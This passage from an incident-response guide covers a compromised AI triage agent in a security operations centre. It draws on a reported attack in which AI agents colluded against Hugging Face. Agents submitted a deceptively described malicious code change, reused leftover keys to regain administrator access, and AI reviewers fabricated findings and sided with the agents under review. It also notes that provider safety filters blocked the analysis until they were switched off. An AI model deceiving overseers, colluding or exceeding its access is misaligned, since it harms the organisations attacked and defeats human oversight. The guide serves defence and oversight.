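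Hugging Face's investigators first gave the attack log to leading AI models through commercial services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then analyzed the log on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems.

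METR ran into the same obstacle even though it was using OpenAI's model at OpenAI's invitation. It could do the work only after OpenAI switched off the filters. A SOC could try to arrange similar access with a provider beforehand, but it would still have to send its logs outside the company.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns them not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material. A SOC can test its chosen model on the complete records of an old incident, including the hostile text, because a cleaned-up example might not trigger a refusal.

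The computing power needed depends on the case. METR used about $400,000 of model access in six days, and OpenAI raised its limit to 400 million tokens a minute. The SOC would need far less for the scanner note. At 87 KB each, the 58 affected sessions total about 5 MB of text, or somewhat over a million tokens, which one well-equipped machine could process.

### Using one AI system to review another's logs

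METR believed it could not have done its investigation in the time available without AI reviewers, but it also documented their mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for a while. The reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages, and the length alone made their work hard to check.

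The reviewing model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the reviewer's summary didn't make the deception clear. A second reviewer suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

METR couldn't rule out that its AI reviewer had deliberately deceived it. The reviewer was GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents based on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no lie in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

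A SOC should still use AI to search its logs, with some precautions:

- The reviewer comes from a different developer than the triage agent's model, which makes shared blind spots less likely.
- It can read the records but has no other tools, because the logs may contain hostile text.
- It cites a record ID for every claim, and an ordinary program checks that the record exists and contains the quoted words.
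- People read some of the sessions that the reviewer considered harmless, as well as those it flagged.

The SOC can measure how much the reviewer misses by hiding 20 known harmful actions in a set of old logs. If the reviewer finds 14, then a session in which it flags nothing is only weak evidence that nothing harmful happened. The reviewer may miss more in a real attack, where the harm could be subtler than the planted actions.

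### Stopping, investigating and restoring the triage agent

If the SOC suspects that someone has compromised the triage agent, it can follow six steps:

1. Stop every session, including the web reader's, and cancel any calls waiting in a queue. The stop control should work from outside the harness, in case an attacker controls the harness. Analysts take over the alert queue, starting with the most serious alerts.
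2. Revoke the credentials of the agent, its sub-agents and the harness, then try each one to confirm that it fails. Replace any keys that can create new credentials as well. On 19 July, some of OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind.
3. Preserve the notes store, tickets, session text, logs and settings before anyone repairs or rebuilds a system, and suspend scheduled deletion.
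4. Rebuild the sequence, starting with what the firewall and other target systems recorded. Match each change to a call in the harness's log, then to what the agent had read, and only then turn to its written reasoning.
5. List every decision that the incident could have affected, including closed alerts, and tell any outside organisation that the agent reached.
6. Restore the agent with clean memory, new credentials and a fix for the cause. A named person who doesn't run the agent approves the restart.

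The third step can also matter in court. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that, after OpenAI's incident, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and other states asked it to preserve documents.

The SOC will be under strong pressure to skip ahead to the sixth step, because 2,000 alerts keep arriving every day. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the risk. Its staff had fixed the weakness they knew about, but those in charge hadn't realized that the agents were working together. The SOC should restart the agent only when it can explain how the incident began and account for every consequential action. If it needs the agent sooner, it can restart the agent with read-only access and have analysts make the changes.

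### Setting targets for drills

Goli recommends a tested procedure for halting an agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. A drill on a test copy of the triage agent shows whether the procedure works and how long it takes. These targets are suggestions for the SOC:

| Measure | Target | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a serious alert to the agent's last call | 15 minutes | 5 hours 34 minutes before OpenAI began stopping runs |
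| Time until every revoked credential fails | 30 minutes | None |
| Share of isolations and firewall changes that investigators can attribute | 100% | None |
| Share of other actions that they can attribute | At least 95% | METR's transcripts covered a little over 90% of message board activity |
| Time to a first list of affected decisions | 8 hours | Hugging Face's analysis took "hours" |
| Time to notify an affected outsider | 24 hours after finding the link | 84 days from the event in the Australian case |

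At its usual rate, the triage agent would make about 250 calls in 15 minutes and about 5,600 in the time OpenAI took. The UK AI Security Institute responded faster, containing its own July incident within roughly an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI. The real gap was probably wider, because the institute's time runs to containment and OpenAI's only to the first attempt to stop its incident. Differences in how clear the alerts were may explain part of the gap.

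An action counts as attributed when investigators can identify the session that caused it, the alert or person behind that session, and the text that led to the action. To test this, the SOC can adapt a method from METR, which picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. The SOC can pick 100 changes at random from its tools' own logs and trace each to its cause. If investigators succeed with 97, the true share of changes they can attribute is probably between about 92% and 99%, so the SOC can't yet be sure that it has met the 95% target.

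The drill should include some changes made from outside the harness with the agent's credential, to see whether investigators wrongly blame the agent. At least one drill a year should start unannounced on a Saturday night, with the engineer who knows the harness best unavailable.
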